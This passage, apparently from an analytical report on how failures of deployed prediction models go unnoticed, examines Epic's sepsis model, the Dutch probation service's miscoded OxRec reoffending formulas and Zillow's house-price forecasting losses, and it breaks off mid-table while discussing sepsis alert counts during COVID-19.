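The Michigan patients came from a different place and period than Epic's training patients, and the researchers also used a different definition of sepsis and different timing. The fall in AUC from 0.76–0.83 to 0.63 does not by itself show which of these differences caused it. Showing drift requires repeated measurements in one place with the same definition, and the 2021 study had no earlier figure for Michigan.

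Timing alone, without any drift, could account for the gap. In Kamran and colleagues' data, counting late scores raises the AUC from 0.62 to 0.87 for the same model at the same hospital over the same years.

The model also appears to transfer poorly between hospitals. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that researchers tested it at nine hospitals in one network between 2020 and 2022 and found that it did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. Sicker patients would produce that pattern because sepsis is harder to tell apart from their other conditions, while ageing training data would not obviously do so.

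A later test gives some evidence against a steady decline in the model's performance. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, ran the original model in the background at four health systems, including Michigan from November 2024 to March 2025. The lowest AUC of the four was 0.65, so Michigan's was at least 0.65 five years after the first study's patients were treated. The comparison is loose because the later test used a different definition of sepsis and included emergency patients who were never admitted.

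Most of the shortfall probably existed from the start and came from Epic's choice of what to predict and when. Some came from differences between hospitals. Drift may have added to it, and the surge of alerts in spring 2020 and a reconstruction by MIT and the news site STAT offer more direct evidence on whether it did.

### Researchers inside the hospital system

The University of Michigan School of Information called the study an "independent investigation" in a 2021 notice, *Singh*, which also mentioned that the university's own health system had adopted the tool. The researchers were independent of Epic, the vendor, but worked for the same university as the tool's operator.

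According to Healthcare Innovation, which drew on reporting by Wired, Singh's health system had asked him to chair a committee overseeing its use of machine learning, and he became curious about vendors that disclosed little about how well their tools worked. The health system held a licence for the sepsis model, so the case is closer to an operator checking its own tools, through people who also publish research, than to outsiders noticing what an operator had overlooked.

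Hospital staff also took part in other tests of the model. One of Kamran's co-authors worked in the hospital's quality analytics division. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) had co-authors from the informatics department of Harris Health, the public hospital system in Houston, and used data that Harris Health had collected to check its own installation.

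The Michigan team were outsiders to the hundreds of other hospitals that had the model. Those hospitals could learn from the paper that the model might be poor, but not how it performed on their own wards. Harris Health still switched on the original version in December 2022, about a year and a half after the paper was published. Ostermayer and colleagues found that during 2023 the model sent alerts in 7,183 of 145,885 emergency visits at two hospitals. Counting only sepsis that began within six hours of an alert, 550 of the alerts were correct, a positive predictive value of 7.6%. The median warning time was zero minutes.

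### A second version and a new definition

Epic released a second version in 2022. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (2022), the company said it had begun work on it in February 2021, four months before the Michigan paper came out. If so, Epic may have recognised the problem on its own before the paper made it public, or it may have been making a routine update.

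Version 2 replaces the weighted sum with a large set of decision trees, and hospitals can refit it to their own records. Epic also dropped billing codes in favour of Sepsis-3, a clinical definition that requires a suspected infection and a marked worsening in organ function. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital and emergency encounters at four health systems, each of which had refitted the model first. To compare the sites fairly, they set each alert threshold so that the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases:

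| Health system | Encounters | AUC | Threshold | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 32,642 | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 36,211 | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 54,420 | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 103,818 | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

This time the AUCs were in line with Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86. The new version performed better than the old one at every site. The old version's positive predictive value had been only 7% to 14%. When the researchers excluded scores from after the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, the new version's AUC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90.

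Most alerts were still false, and the sites differed widely. Emory's threshold of 37 could be far from right for another hospital's patients. Michigan's figure of 60% also leaves out 30% of its sepsis cases, because those patients became septic within the first hour, before a blood count was available, and Epic advises against relying on scores from that period. If those cases count as missed, the model caught about 42% of Michigan's sepsis cases.

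It would be a mistake to read the rise from 0.63 to as much as 0.92 as the improvement from one version to the next. On the same new encounters, the old version had AUCs of 0.65 to 0.84. Much of the difference comes from the definition and from who is in the sample. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, show both effects with 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts. They ran version 2 silently, meaning that staff did not see the scores, and compared the same scores with three definitions:

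| Definition of sepsis | Main use | Cases | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Clinical research | 5,832 | 0.89 |
| SEP-1 | Hospital quality reporting | 2,366 | 0.94 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | CDC surveillance | 3,881 | 0.85 |

Changing the definition of sepsis moved the AUC by 0.09, almost as much as the 0.10 difference between the best and worst of the four health systems. The mix of patients mattered more. About two thirds of the encounters were emergency visits that ended without admission, and sepsis was rare among them. Under Sepsis-3, the AUC was 0.89 for all encounters but 0.75 for patients admitted from the emergency department. The invented hospital showed the same case-mix effect in the opposite direction.

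The model's measured performance also depends on how many times each patient is counted. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested version 2, without local refitting, on 31,951 hospital visits at Tufts Medicine near Boston. With one score per visit, the AUC was 0.86 and the positive predictive value was 14.5%. When they assessed the predictions hour by hour, checking whether sepsis followed each one within eight hours, the AUC was 0.62 and the positive predictive value was 4%. The hourly method also involves arbitrary choices, such as the eight-hour window, but it is closer to the experience of a nurse who sees alerts throughout a shift and doesn't know which will be the patient's highest.

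Even with better definitions of sepsis, the outcome data still depend on what doctors do. Sepsis-3, as these studies apply it, requires staff to have ordered cultures and antibiotics. If the model doesn't flag a patient with sepsis and doctors also miss it, the records show no case, and the lack of an alert counts as correct. The opposite error is possible in live use, where an alert may prompt the orders that make a patient count as septic. Wong, Currey and colleagues checked for this and found no significant change in sepsis rates after version 2 went live, which is reassuring but cannot rule out smaller effects.

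### Access, motive and time

Each of these tests needed timestamped scores, orders and laboratory results for tens of thousands of hospital stays. Outsiders can rarely get such data. Tuttle and colleagues could not release theirs under the terms of their ethics review, and the four health systems in the larger study did not share patient data even with one another. Each ran the analysis separately, and the researchers pooled the results.

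Hospitals that have the data to check a model may still not do so. Wong, Currey and colleagues note that health systems commonly adopt sepsis models without validating them internally. At Michigan, a committee was asking questions at a time when a researcher wanted to publish the answer. The study also needed a hospital that was willing to have its experience published. An unwilling hospital can run the same analysis and switch the model off without telling anyone, so any count of who noticed will omit its discovery.

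Validation by researchers was also slow. Epic released the original model in 2018. The last Michigan patients in the study were in hospital in October 2019, and the paper appeared 20 months later, in June 2021. It is not known when in that period the team first saw the result. The results for version 2 from four health systems came out in February 2026, more than three years after its release. By August 2025, Epic counted 95 organisations using version 2, with 731 hospitals between them, and more than 100 still using the original.

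## Investigation by journalists and government inspectors

The Michigan researchers could test Epic's model because they worked for the university whose hospitals ran it. Journalists and government inspectors are outsiders, and they differ mainly in what they can access. Reporters usually have neither the model nor its stored outputs, so they compare public records, as Nature did with the flu estimates and the press did with the houses Zillow listed for sale, or they build an imitation of the model and test that. Inspectors who supervise the operator can read the software.

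In 2022 the health news site STAT and researchers at MIT built imitations of two commercial sepsis models and tested how well they performed over time. In February 2026 the Dutch Justice and Security Inspectorate reported that the country's probation service had been using a faulty version of its model for predicting reoffending since 2018.

### An imitation of two sepsis models

*AI Gone Astray*, a technical supplement by Yang, Karstens and colleagues (2022), describes the method behind STAT's article. The STAT reporter Casey Ross is one of its four authors. The team wanted to know how well the sepsis models of Epic and a smaller company, Dascena, would perform over the years. Neither model is public, but the kinds of inputs each uses are known. Dascena's uses age and six vital signs, such as heart rate and temperature. Epic's uses more than 40 inputs, including diagnoses of chronic illness.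 The team looked for the same inputs in MIMIC-IV, a research database with records of more than 50,000 intensive-care patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Anyone who completes a certification course can download the database.

For each patient with sepsis, the team took 24 hours of records ending six hours before onset. For the others they picked a random moment and did the same. A model then had to tell the two groups apart. The team trained each model on patients from 2008 to 2010 and tested it on other patients from those years and on three later groups. As a comparison, they trained and tested models on a random mix of patients from all years, which is a common way to develop such models. For each set of inputs they built a logistic regression, the type Epic really used, and a recurrent neural network, a more flexible model that reads the hourly measurements in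 sequence. The table gives average AUCs over three runs:

| Inputs and type of model | Random mix | 2008–10 | 2011–13 | 2014–16 | 2017–19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epic's, neural network | 0.787 | 0.729 | 0.723 | 0.578 | 0.525 |
| Epic's, logistic regression | 0.724 | 0.706 | 0.701 | 0.679 | 0.626 |
| Epic's without diagnosis codes, neural network | 0.783 | 0.716 | 0.731 | 0.721 | 0.671 |
| Epic's without diagnosis codes, logistic regression | 0.669 | 0.715 | 0.702 | 0.692 | 0.633 |
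| Dascena's, neural network | 0.764 | 0.723 | 0.726 | 0.730 | 0.707 |
| Dascena's, logistic regression | 0.731 | 0.687 | 0.696 | 0.682 | 0.640 |

With Epic's inputs, the neural network's AUC fell from 0.729 to 0.525, barely better than guessing. The same type of model had an AUC of 0.787 on the random mix, so a developer who tested it in the usual way would have seen no sign of trouble. The AUC of the imitations of Dascena's model fell much less, because inputs such as heart rate meant the same in 2008 and 2019, while many of Epic's inputs depend on how a hospital keeps its records.

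### The test without diagnosis codes

American hospitals record diagnoses with codes from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD). In October 2015 the Boston hospital switched from the ninth edition to the tenth, which has different codes for the same illnesses. The models trained on 2008–2010 data had learned only from ninth-edition codes, so they could not use a diabetes diagnosis recorded with a tenth-edition code.

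To test whether the switch had caused the fall, Yang and colleagues removed the nine diagnoses that depended on ICD codes, including diabetes, high blood pressure and heart failure, and retrained the models with every other setting unchanged. The neural network's fall was then 0.045 instead of 0.204, as expected if the codes were the cause. Removing them barely changed its AUC on the random mix, which went from 0.787 to 0.783.

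The logistic regression's AUC, by contrast, fell by 0.080 with the codes and by 0.082 without them, so the change of codes explains none of its decline. Yang and colleagues conclude that this change was a major cause of degradation in the models with Epic's inputs, but their figures support this only for the neural network, and Epic's first model was a logistic regression.

One possible cause of the rest of the decline is a change in how the hospital tested for infection. Between the first and last periods, the number of swabs fell by 57% and the number of screening tests for MRSA, a drug-resistant bacterium, by 86%. Staff also took fewer samples during the first ten hours of a stay. Under the Sepsis-3 definition, which the team used, later sampling can make the recorded onset later even if patients fall ill no later than before. The average recorded onset moved from 9 to 12 hours into the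 stay. Clinicians the team interviewed thought the hospital's acquisitions and partnerships had changed its mix of patients and, with it, its routines.

### What an imitation can establish

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not directly reflect how Epic's or Dascena's products perform, because they trained their own models on published lists of inputs. They also note that they did not account for the possibility that a hospital might retrain its model as its records change. STAT claimed in its headline that shifts in patient data "send popular algorithms reeling", although the team had not tested any popular algorithm.

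The training data also differed. Epic used data from three health systems between 2013 and 2015, while the imitation was trained on data from a single hospital. Most of Epic's data predated the switch too, so its developers faced the same problem with the codes. They could have solved it by translating old codes into new ones, but no one can tell from the imitation whether they did.

The reconstruction is only weak evidence about whether Epic's own model had drifted. The version most like Epic's model lost 0.08 over about nine years, close to the drop that Guo and colleagues found in their own sepsis model over a similar period, so a loss of that size in the real model is plausible. But the two Michigan tests of the real model show no such drop, and even a loose comparison between them should count for more than a measurement of a copy.

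The imitation is more useful as a warning. It revealed a specific hazard, so any hospital with a sepsis model could then ask its vendor what had happened to the diagnosis inputs in October 2015. The team needed no permission from Epic or from hospitals using its model, and they published their code so that others could repeat the work. They showed that a model could fail without anyone noticing, but they did not strictly notice a failure themselves, because nobody at STAT or MIT saw the outputs of a live model.

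### Reading the source code

The Dutch probation service consists of three organisations that advise prosecutors and judges about suspects and convicted people. For each advisory report, an officer enters thirteen facts about the person into OxRec, including age, income and drug use. The software estimates the person's chance of reoffending within one year and within two, with separate figures for reoffending in general and for violent reoffending. For general reoffending, a chance below 30% counts as low risk, 30% to 50% as medium and above 50% as high. In 2023 and 2024 the service used the tool just over 43,500 times a year.

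According to *Risicovol algoritmegebruik*, the Inspectorate began supervising algorithms in 2025 and chose the probation service partly because of older concerns about discrimination and partly because OxRec's results reach the courtroom. It was not acting on a suspicion that the numbers were wrong. Between January and October 2025, the inspectors interviewed employees, including IT staff, and read the source code, design documents and version history. They checked the software against the formulas that OxRec's developers at the University of Oxford had published.

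The software had swapped the formulas for prisoners and non-prisoners, so it underestimated the risk of prisoners and overestimated that of everyone else. It also classed people who had spent less than six months in prison as non-prisoners, but because of the swap they still got the prisoners' formula, as they should have. In the formula for general reoffending, the weight for drug misuse was 0.512 instead of 0.571. The version history showed that all three faults had been there since the launch in 2018.

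The wrong weight did less damage than the swap. OxRec is a Cox regression, so each risk factor multiplies the rate of reoffending by e raised to the power of its weight. The correct weight for drug misuse, 0.571, raises the rate by 77%, while the wrong one raised it by 67%. For someone who misused drugs, this fault alone would have lowered a correct risk of 40% to about 38%.

The inspectors also objected to how the Dutch version dropped two of OxRec's fifteen original inputs. The service left out migration background to avoid discrimination, and severe mental illness, such as psychosis, because the Dutch test data did not include it. Nobody refitted the formula without these inputs. The software gives every person 30.75% of the weight for a migration background, because 30.75% of the Swedish prisoners in the training data had one, and it assumes that nobody has a severe mental illness. Researchers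 use such shortcuts when they test a model on a whole population, but the shortcuts produce errors when applied to individuals. For example, a person with psychosis gets a lower score than the model was designed to give.

### What the figure of 21% counts

To measure the combined effect, the inspectors generated every possible combination of answers, just over 2.9 million. They calculated the risk for each one as the developers intended, and again as the service's software did.

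| | General reoffending | Violent reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| Correct risk category | 78.8% | 94.2% |
| Category too low | 14.4% | 4.2% |
| Category too high | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| Average underestimate | 4.9 points | 1.0 point |
| Average overestimate | 6.2 points | 0.8 points |

The calculated chance was never exactly right, though the error sometimes rounded to zero. The error was large enough to put the person in the wrong category in about 21% of combinations for general reoffending and 6% for violent reoffending. The share was lower for violent reoffending because OxRec's formulas for prisoners and non-prisoners differ less there.

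These percentages are shares of combinations, not people. The simulation counts each combination once, however rare it is in reality, so half of the 2.9 million describe women and half describe people with a severe mental illness. The service's real clients are not split this way, so the true share of wrong categories could be well above or below 21%. In its press statement, which the trade publication Security Management reprinted, the Inspectorate blurred this distinction by referring to wrong estimates in about a quarter of the service's advice.

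A wrong category can mean that a dangerous person gets too little supervision or a harmless one too much. The Inspectorate did not investigate how often either happened. In *Vragen van het lid Struijs (50PLUS) aan de Staatssecretaris* (Struijs and Van Bruggen, 2026), a written exchange with a member of parliament, State Secretary Van Bruggen explains that nobody can establish afterwards whether the faults changed officers' advice, because a human judgement cannot be reconstructed.

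That is true of the advice, but counting the wrong scores would not require reconstructing anyone's judgement. The Inspectorate mentions that the service could have retrained OxRec on the data it had collected since 2018. If those data include the thirteen answers, the service could run the correct formulas on them and count how many real people the software put in the wrong category. The count would miss the effect of severe mental illness, which officers could not enter, but it would be a better figure than 21%.

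### Why the error lasted seven years

The probation service had checks, but they did not test the running software. In an external validation before the launch, OxRec's developers tested only the formula, on 15,401 Dutch people from 2011 and 2012. The AUC was 0.68, compared with 0.75 in Sweden, and the formula overestimated reoffending so much that the developers scaled all the predictions down.

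The service never repeated the validation, so nobody knows how well OxRec's formula suits current Dutch offenders. It may suit them poorly, because its weights come from Swedish prisoners from 2001 to 2009. The Dutch service also applies it to unconvicted suspects, and eleven of the thirteen inputs have different definitions in the Netherlands. For example, people in the Swedish data counted as employed if they had at least four hours of paid work a month, while the Dutch service also counts volunteering and looking after children.

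With outcome data, the service could have spotted the swap from about 2020, when the first two-year predictions could be checked. But comparing only the overall totals might not have revealed it. In an invented example, 45% of 1,000 prisoners and 35% of 1,000 non-prisoners reoffend, but the swapped formulas predict 35% and 45%. The predicted and actual totals are both 800, so the errors show up only when the two groups are checked separately.

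Probation officers were badly placed to notice. They often don't find out whether the people they advised on reoffend, and the service saw OxRec partly as a way to make up for this. Officers saw the percentage but not the weights that produced it. They had heard in a training podcast that their own judgement was as reliable as tossing a coin, so an officer who found a score odd had more reason to doubt their own judgement than the software. Officers also saw OxRec's result immediately before entering their own conclusion. The two matched in 78% of cases, but nobody can tell how often they would have matched if officers had not seen the score first.

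OxRec also had critics outside the service. In 2020 Gijs van Dijck, a professor, argued in a law journal that its neighbourhood score could act as a stand-in for ethnicity. The newspaper Trouw covered his argument, and a member of parliament put questions to the minister. The service replied in the same journal that the neighbourhood score changed the results by only 0–2% on average. Seena Fazel, first author of the studies behind OxRec, co-wrote the reply. They were all debating the published model, but the service's software was calculating something else.

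An outsider could in principle have found the error without seeing any code, because the formula is public and the service's reports include the percentage that OxRec calculated. A defence lawyer who knew a client's thirteen answers could have redone the calculation. This would have been harder for a journalist working from court records. The Inspectorate found 97 published judgments that referred to OxRec's estimates, but only a few gave the percentage, and nobody can check a percentage without the answers used to calculate it.

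The easiest check for the service itself would have been to enter a few made-up people and compare the results with those from the published formula. Since nearly every combination came out wrong, almost any test case could have exposed the error before launch, without waiting two years for outcomes. The inspectors concluded that the service had too few software tests to detect it. No single person or committee was responsible for the algorithms, and knowledge about them was spread across the three organisations. The service also thought that OxRec was not an AI system, because it does not keep learning while in use, and so had not prepared for the EU's AI Act. The Inspectorate disagrees and considers it a high-risk system under that law, with most of the obligations applying from August 2030.

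### A borderline case

OxRec's software was wrong from the day it launched and is not known to have got worse afterwards, so it doesn't fit the usual meaning of silent failure well.

The inspectors did not measure the software's accuracy either, because they compared it with the intended formula and not with records of who reoffended. The swap very probably made the predictions worse, but nobody knows by how much. The intended formula may also have become less accurate since 2012, and repairing the software will not show whether it has.

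The case is still useful for studying how faults are noticed or missed, because few are this easy to find. The correct formula was public, the error was the same every day, and finding it required no outcome data. Yet it persisted through seven years of compulsory use, a public controversy and questions in parliament. A gradual loss of accuracy at the same service would have been much harder to find, because a model can drift even when its code is correct.

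The inspectors' other results show this limit of reading code. They also examined three tools that the service uses for men suspected or convicted of sex offences, and found that the scoring was programmed correctly in all three. But the service had never validated any of them. Its documents contained no Dutch validation for two of the tools, so it is unclear whether those two work for the men the service assesses. The third had been tested on Dutch data from 1995 to 2002, with an AUC of 0.74 but without a test of calibration.

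### From the first findings to the pause

The inspectors told the boards of the three organisations about their first findings in July 2025. The service corrected the swapped formulas that autumn, according to the government's response, *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid, 2026). It stopped using OxRec on 12 February 2026, the day the report became public. The service knew of the error about seven months before the public did. At the usual rate, officers would have used the tool some 25,000 times in those months, with the formulas still swapped until the autumn.

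Van Bruggen defended the delay by saying that the service first had to make new working arrangements and could not responsibly pause OxRec any sooner. The Inspectorate had written that suspending OxRec would be logical if the service could not repair the faults quickly. It added that the service had warned that a suspension would be very harmful to its work, but that the inspectors had not examined this claim.

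During the pause, officers estimate the risk of reoffending from a structured questionnaire and their own judgement, with measures such as a second reading by a colleague. The Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid says that the service wants to use OxRec again once it has made all the improvements, including a full check of the software. The service has also accepted the recommendation to validate and retrain the model regularly. In March 2026 OxRec was still out of use, and Van Bruggen expected to report to parliament on the improvements that autumn.

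## Financial loss: Zillow's home-buying programme

Zillow, which runs the most visited property website in the United States, used a price forecast to buy thousands of houses with its own money, so the forecast's errors cost it money. The Dutch probation service had no such losses when OxRec put a suspect in the wrong risk category. On 2 November 2021 Zillow (2021) announced that it would close its home-buying programme, Zillow Offers, cut its workforce by about a quarter and write down the value of its houses by $304 million.

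### From a forecast to a cash offer

Zillow Offers was an "iBuyer", a business that buys houses quickly for cash, renovates them and resells them. Zillow already had a well-known model, the Zestimate, which estimates what a house is worth today. An iBuyer also has to predict what the house will sell for once it has been renovated and a buyer has been found. Rich Barton, Zillow's co-founder and chief executive, said that the programme depended on forecasting prices accurately three to six months ahead (Fortune, 2021).

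A hypothetical house would sell for $400,000 today, close to the average for the homes Zillow sold at the end of 2021. Prices have been rising by 1.5% a month, and the model extrapolates this growth to forecast a resale price of $431,000 in five months. Renovating, holding and selling the house will cost $35,000, so a company willing to break even can offer the owner $396,000. If price growth instead slows to 0.2% a month, the house sells for $404,000 and the company loses $27,000, or 6.7% of the sale price, even though house prices never fell. This is concept drift, because the house is the same but the relation between its features and its future price has changed.

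On its earnings call of 2 November, Zillow (2021) told analysts that its targets required the average profit or loss per house to stay within 200 basis points, or 2% of the sale price. That is about $8,000 on the hypothetical house. Misjudging price growth by 0.4 percentage points a month would use up that margin in five months.

Zillow could see an error in the model's price only when it resold the house. At the time of purchase, the owner took the money, Zillow recorded the house at the price it had paid, and the model priced the next house in the same way.

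### The first large error was a profit

The houses that Zillow sold in the second quarter of 2021 earned an average of 576 basis points, nearly three times the upper limit. Allen Parker, the finance chief, said on the call that the company's forecasting had not kept up with how fast prices were rising. For the fourth quarter, Zillow expected to lose 500 to 700 basis points. Zillow (2022) reported in a letter to shareholders that it had actually lost 619 basis points, or $24,738 per house. The average result had fallen by about 12% of the sale price in half a year.

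By the end of June, the error in Zillow's forecasts had already exceeded the company's own limits. But the error had made money, and Zillow responded to its good results early in the year by buying houses faster. An alarm set at 200 basis points in either direction would have gone off at the start of the third quarter. Zillow bought 9,680 houses during that quarter.

Such an alarm might not have helped, because staff who learned that the forecasts had been too low would naturally have raised them just as price growth was about to slow.

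The division's overall result was also a poor guide, because a young business is expected to lose money. Zillow's accounts show that the Homes division lost $118 million before tax in the first half of 2021, even though the average house sold in the second quarter earned far more than planned. Someone looking only at the overall result would have seen continued losses, with no sign that the cause had changed.

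### How losses build up before the first bad sale

In the third quarter Zillow sold 3,032 houses (Michigan Public, 2021), less than a third of the number it bought. The value of its inventory rose from $491 million at the end of 2020 to $3.76 billion at the end of September 2021, according to Zillow's *Reported Consolidated Results* (2021).

This affects the timing of a loss. For example, a hypothetical fast-growing company sells every house exactly four months after buying it. Its forecasts go wrong at the start of May, and from then on it loses $20,000 on every house it buys.

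| Month | Houses bought | Houses sold | Losses on sales so far | Losses waiting in unsold houses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | 1,000 | 200 | $0 | $20 million |
| June | 1,500 | 400 | $0 | $50 million |
| July | 2,000 | 600 | $0 | $90 million |
| August | 2,500 | 800 | $0 | $140 million |
| September | 3,000 | 1,000 | $20 million | $180 million |

Until the end of August the company sells only houses that it bought before May, and all of those sales go well. The first bad sales come in September, and by the end of that month the company has seen losses of $20 million, a tenth of the $200 million it will lose even if it never buys another house. If it had bought a steady 1,000 houses a month from May, the total would have been $100 million. The hidden loss is the loss per house multiplied by the number of houses bought during the waiting time, so it grows if the company buys faster or takes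 longer to sell.

Zillow had more houses than it could renovate, and Barton said the resulting delays increased its exposure to price changes. When it announced the closure, it still had to complete purchases it had agreed before the end of September, and it expected a further $240–265 million in losses, mostly on those houses.

A company can recognise a loss before a sale. At the end of each quarter, Zillow compared what its houses had cost with what it now expected to sell them for, minus selling costs. The $304 million was the shortfall at the end of September. This check is much faster than waiting for buyers, but it relies on another price forecast, and Zillow's next forecast was too low. The fourth-quarter write-down was $93 million, about $160 million less than Zillow had estimated on the day it gave up home-buying because it could not predict house prices.

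### From the pause to the closure

The public learned of the trouble over sixteen days, starting on 17 October 2021, when Bloomberg reported that Zillow Offers would stop making new purchases for the rest of the year. Zillow confirmed this the next day and blamed a renovation backlog and a shortage of labour and supplies. Those problems were real, but Zillow did not mention its price forecasts.

On 25 October the property analyst Mike DelPrete looked at Zillow's 250 current listings in Phoenix, Arizona, and found that the asking prices were a median of 6.2%, or $29,000, below what Zillow had paid (*Priced to Sell*, DelPrete, 2021). Zillow had cut the price of 182 of the houses by an average of $41,000. A few months earlier, iBuyers in Phoenix had typically resold houses for about 10% more than they paid. In Atlanta, Zillow's median asking price was still above its purchase price, though by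 less than before.

On 31 October the investment bank KeyBanc reported that Zillow was asking less than it had paid for many of the houses it was selling. On 1 November Bloomberg reported that Zillow was trying to sell about 7,000 houses to investors for $2.8 billion. Zillow announced the closure on 2 November, and its share price fell by 32% over two days (Stempel, 2026, *Zillow to pay $212.5 million to settle class action*).

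The analysts needed only the price Zillow had paid for each house and its current asking price, not access to Zillow's model. A house listed below its purchase price will almost certainly lose money, since the seller also has to cover renovation and selling costs. The comparison is biased because houses that sell quickly disappear from the listings while overpriced ones stay, which may account for some of the gap in Phoenix. It also can't reveal the problem before Zillow acts, because Zillow set the asking prices and must already have lowered its own valuation of those houses.

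A bigger limitation was that the listings showed only part of what Zillow owned. It had roughly 10,000 houses at the end of September, many of them waiting for renovation, and DelPrete's Phoenix sample covered about 2.5% of the total. DelPrete called the Phoenix figures "a catastrophic failure in pricing", but put the loss on those listings at only $7 million and predicted that it would not stop Zillow. Zillow gave up buying homes eight days later. DelPrete had correctly diagnosed the pricing failure from public data, but he could not use those data to find out how many similar houses Zillow had yet to list, or how much risk it was prepared to take.

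### Unpredictable prices or raised offers?

Zillow blamed the housing market. "Our observed error rate has been far more volatile than we thought possible," Barton said on the call, quoted in Inman's *Zillow sees revenue tick up as tension mounts over iBuyer fallout* (2021). The pandemic had first frozen the market and then sent prices up at an unprecedented rate. Parker added that prices kept rising in the second half of 2021 but much more slowly, so forecasts that had been too low became too high.

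Barton thought Zillow could solve the forecasting problem in most markets. But the business would have to become much larger to make money, and at ten or twenty times the size, an error like this one could put the whole company at risk.

Other companies' results give Zillow's explanation some support. According to Zillow's *Q3 2021 iBuyer Report*, the median markup between purchase and resale for all iBuyers fell from 6.7% in the second quarter to 1.8% in the third. The slowdown therefore hurt Zillow's competitors as well, although the figure includes Zillow's own houses.

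However, Redfin, a rival with a much smaller home-buying business, began lowering its offers in March 2021 because it expected price growth to slow that summer. RealTrends (2021) quotes its chief executive, Glenn Kelman, as saying that the houses Redfin sold in the third quarter went for an average of 101.1% of their forecast price. Kelman was speaking in the week of the closure of Zillow's programme and had good reason to stress the contrast, and Redfin had sold only 388 houses that quarter. Still, an average so close to the forecast suggests that prices that summer could be predicted. DelPrete also found that Opendoor, another large iBuyer, compared well with Zillow.

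Zillow investors sued in November 2021 and offered a different explanation. They allege that Zillow, having fallen behind its rivals, started a programme called "Project Ketchup" to speed up its purchases. They say purchasing managers raised the algorithm's offers by as much as 7%, using across-the-board increases called "overlays". They also allege that Zillow caused the renovation backlog by cutting what it paid contractors, who then turned work down. According to the complaint, purchases more than doubled in a single quarter, and Zillow publicly credited better pricing models and strong demand.

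Judge Thomas Zilly set out these allegations in August 2024 in an order allowing the investors to sue as a group. The federal appeals court in San Francisco, the Ninth Circuit, upheld that order in September 2025. The dispute was about whether the disclosures in October and November 2021 could have affected the share price, so neither court had to decide whether the allegations were true. The Ninth Circuit (2025) went no further than writing that Zillow's earlier statements "may have obscured how Zillow's pricing model misfired".

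Zillow's use of manual overlays does not seem to be in dispute, since the company argued on appeal that it had not revealed them until 9 and 17 November 2021, after the period covered by the lawsuit. How large and systematic the overlays were, and how much of the loss they caused, remain contested.

The investors say that Zillow overpaid by an average of 5–7%, about the same percentage as the overlays. The match is suggestive, but weaker than it looks, because the 5–7% appears to be Zillow's forecast loss of 500 to 700 basis points, which also includes the costs of renovating, holding and selling the homes.

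A loss of that size could have arisen either way. Suppose a house will bring in $400,000 after all costs, and the company pays $428,000 for it. The model failed if it forecast $428,000, but it worked if it forecast $400,000 and a manager added 7%. The accounts show a $28,000 loss in both cases. To tell them apart, someone would need the original forecast for each house, any increase that staff added, and the final sale price.

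Parker's account and the complaint could also both be right. One conjecture is that the forecasts were too low in the spring, so raising the offers by hand was a sensible correction at first but became expensive as soon as price growth slowed.

A trial might have made the records for each house public. Wolfe (2026), in *US Supreme Court won't hear Zillow's bid to escape investor class action*, reports that the Supreme Court turned down Zillow's appeal on 5 October 2026. Zillow's lawyers had argued that the company disclosed the risks of a new business that simply did not work out. On 27 October Zillow agreed to pay the investors $212.5 million, and it expects its insurers to cover about $48 million of that. It admitted no wrongdoing, and the judge still has to approve the agreement.

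*Zillow $212.5M Investor Settlement Over Zillow Offers* (Levine, 2026) reports that a jury trial had been set for September 2027 and that separate shareholder lawsuits against Zillow's directors and officers are still pending. If the judge approves the settlement, no jury in the main case will decide how much of the loss came from the model and how much from the people who used it.

### Errors that cost the operator nothing

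Zillow could hardly have overlooked its losses for long, because its accounts recorded both the purchase price and the sale price of each house. Nobody disputes what a house sold for, whereas researchers do dispute what counts as sepsis. People with the authority to act also saw the loss, and Zillow closed the programme about a month after the end of the quarter in which the loss appeared.

Even so, the accounts recorded only some of the model's errors. When an offer was too low, the owner usually turned it down, and Zillow missed a possible deal but recorded no loss. Barton said about 90% of the serious sellers who asked for an offer did not sell to Zillow.

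A company can lose money even if its forecasts are right on average. Suppose a company makes 1,000 offers, of which half are 5% too high and half are 5% too low. If 80 owners accept the high offers and 20 accept the low ones, the company buys 100 houses and overpays by an average of 3%. Such a loss can occur without any drift, so it doesn't prove that the model has got worse.

Most of the other models in these cases caused no financial loss that their operators would have noticed. Google gave its flu estimates away, so an estimate that was double the true figure caused some embarrassment but lost the company no revenue. When the Epic model missed a case of sepsis, the patient was harmed. The late diagnosis may also have cost the hospital money, for example through a longer stay, but nobody could have traced that cost to a missing alert without matching scores to patient records, as the Michigan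 researchers did. If OxRec rated a suspect too high, the suspect might have faced stricter supervision, and if it rated someone too low, a future victim might have been harmed. The probation service's accounts would not have recorded either outcome as the cost of a wrong formula.

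## Reports from the people who use a model

In April 2020, nurses at the University of Michigan's hospitals reported that the Epic sepsis model was sending too many alerts, and the university paused the alerts. The hospitals had admitted their first COVID-19 patient three to four weeks earlier. The validation study of the model at the same hospitals appeared 14 months later.

Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, later checked whether the number of alerts had risen. They collected the model's scores from 24 hospitals in four health systems, including Michigan's, and aligned them by the week of each hospital's first COVID-19 case. They used an alert threshold of 6 at every hospital and counted at most one alert per patient per day.

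| Weeks from first COVID-19 case | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 before | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
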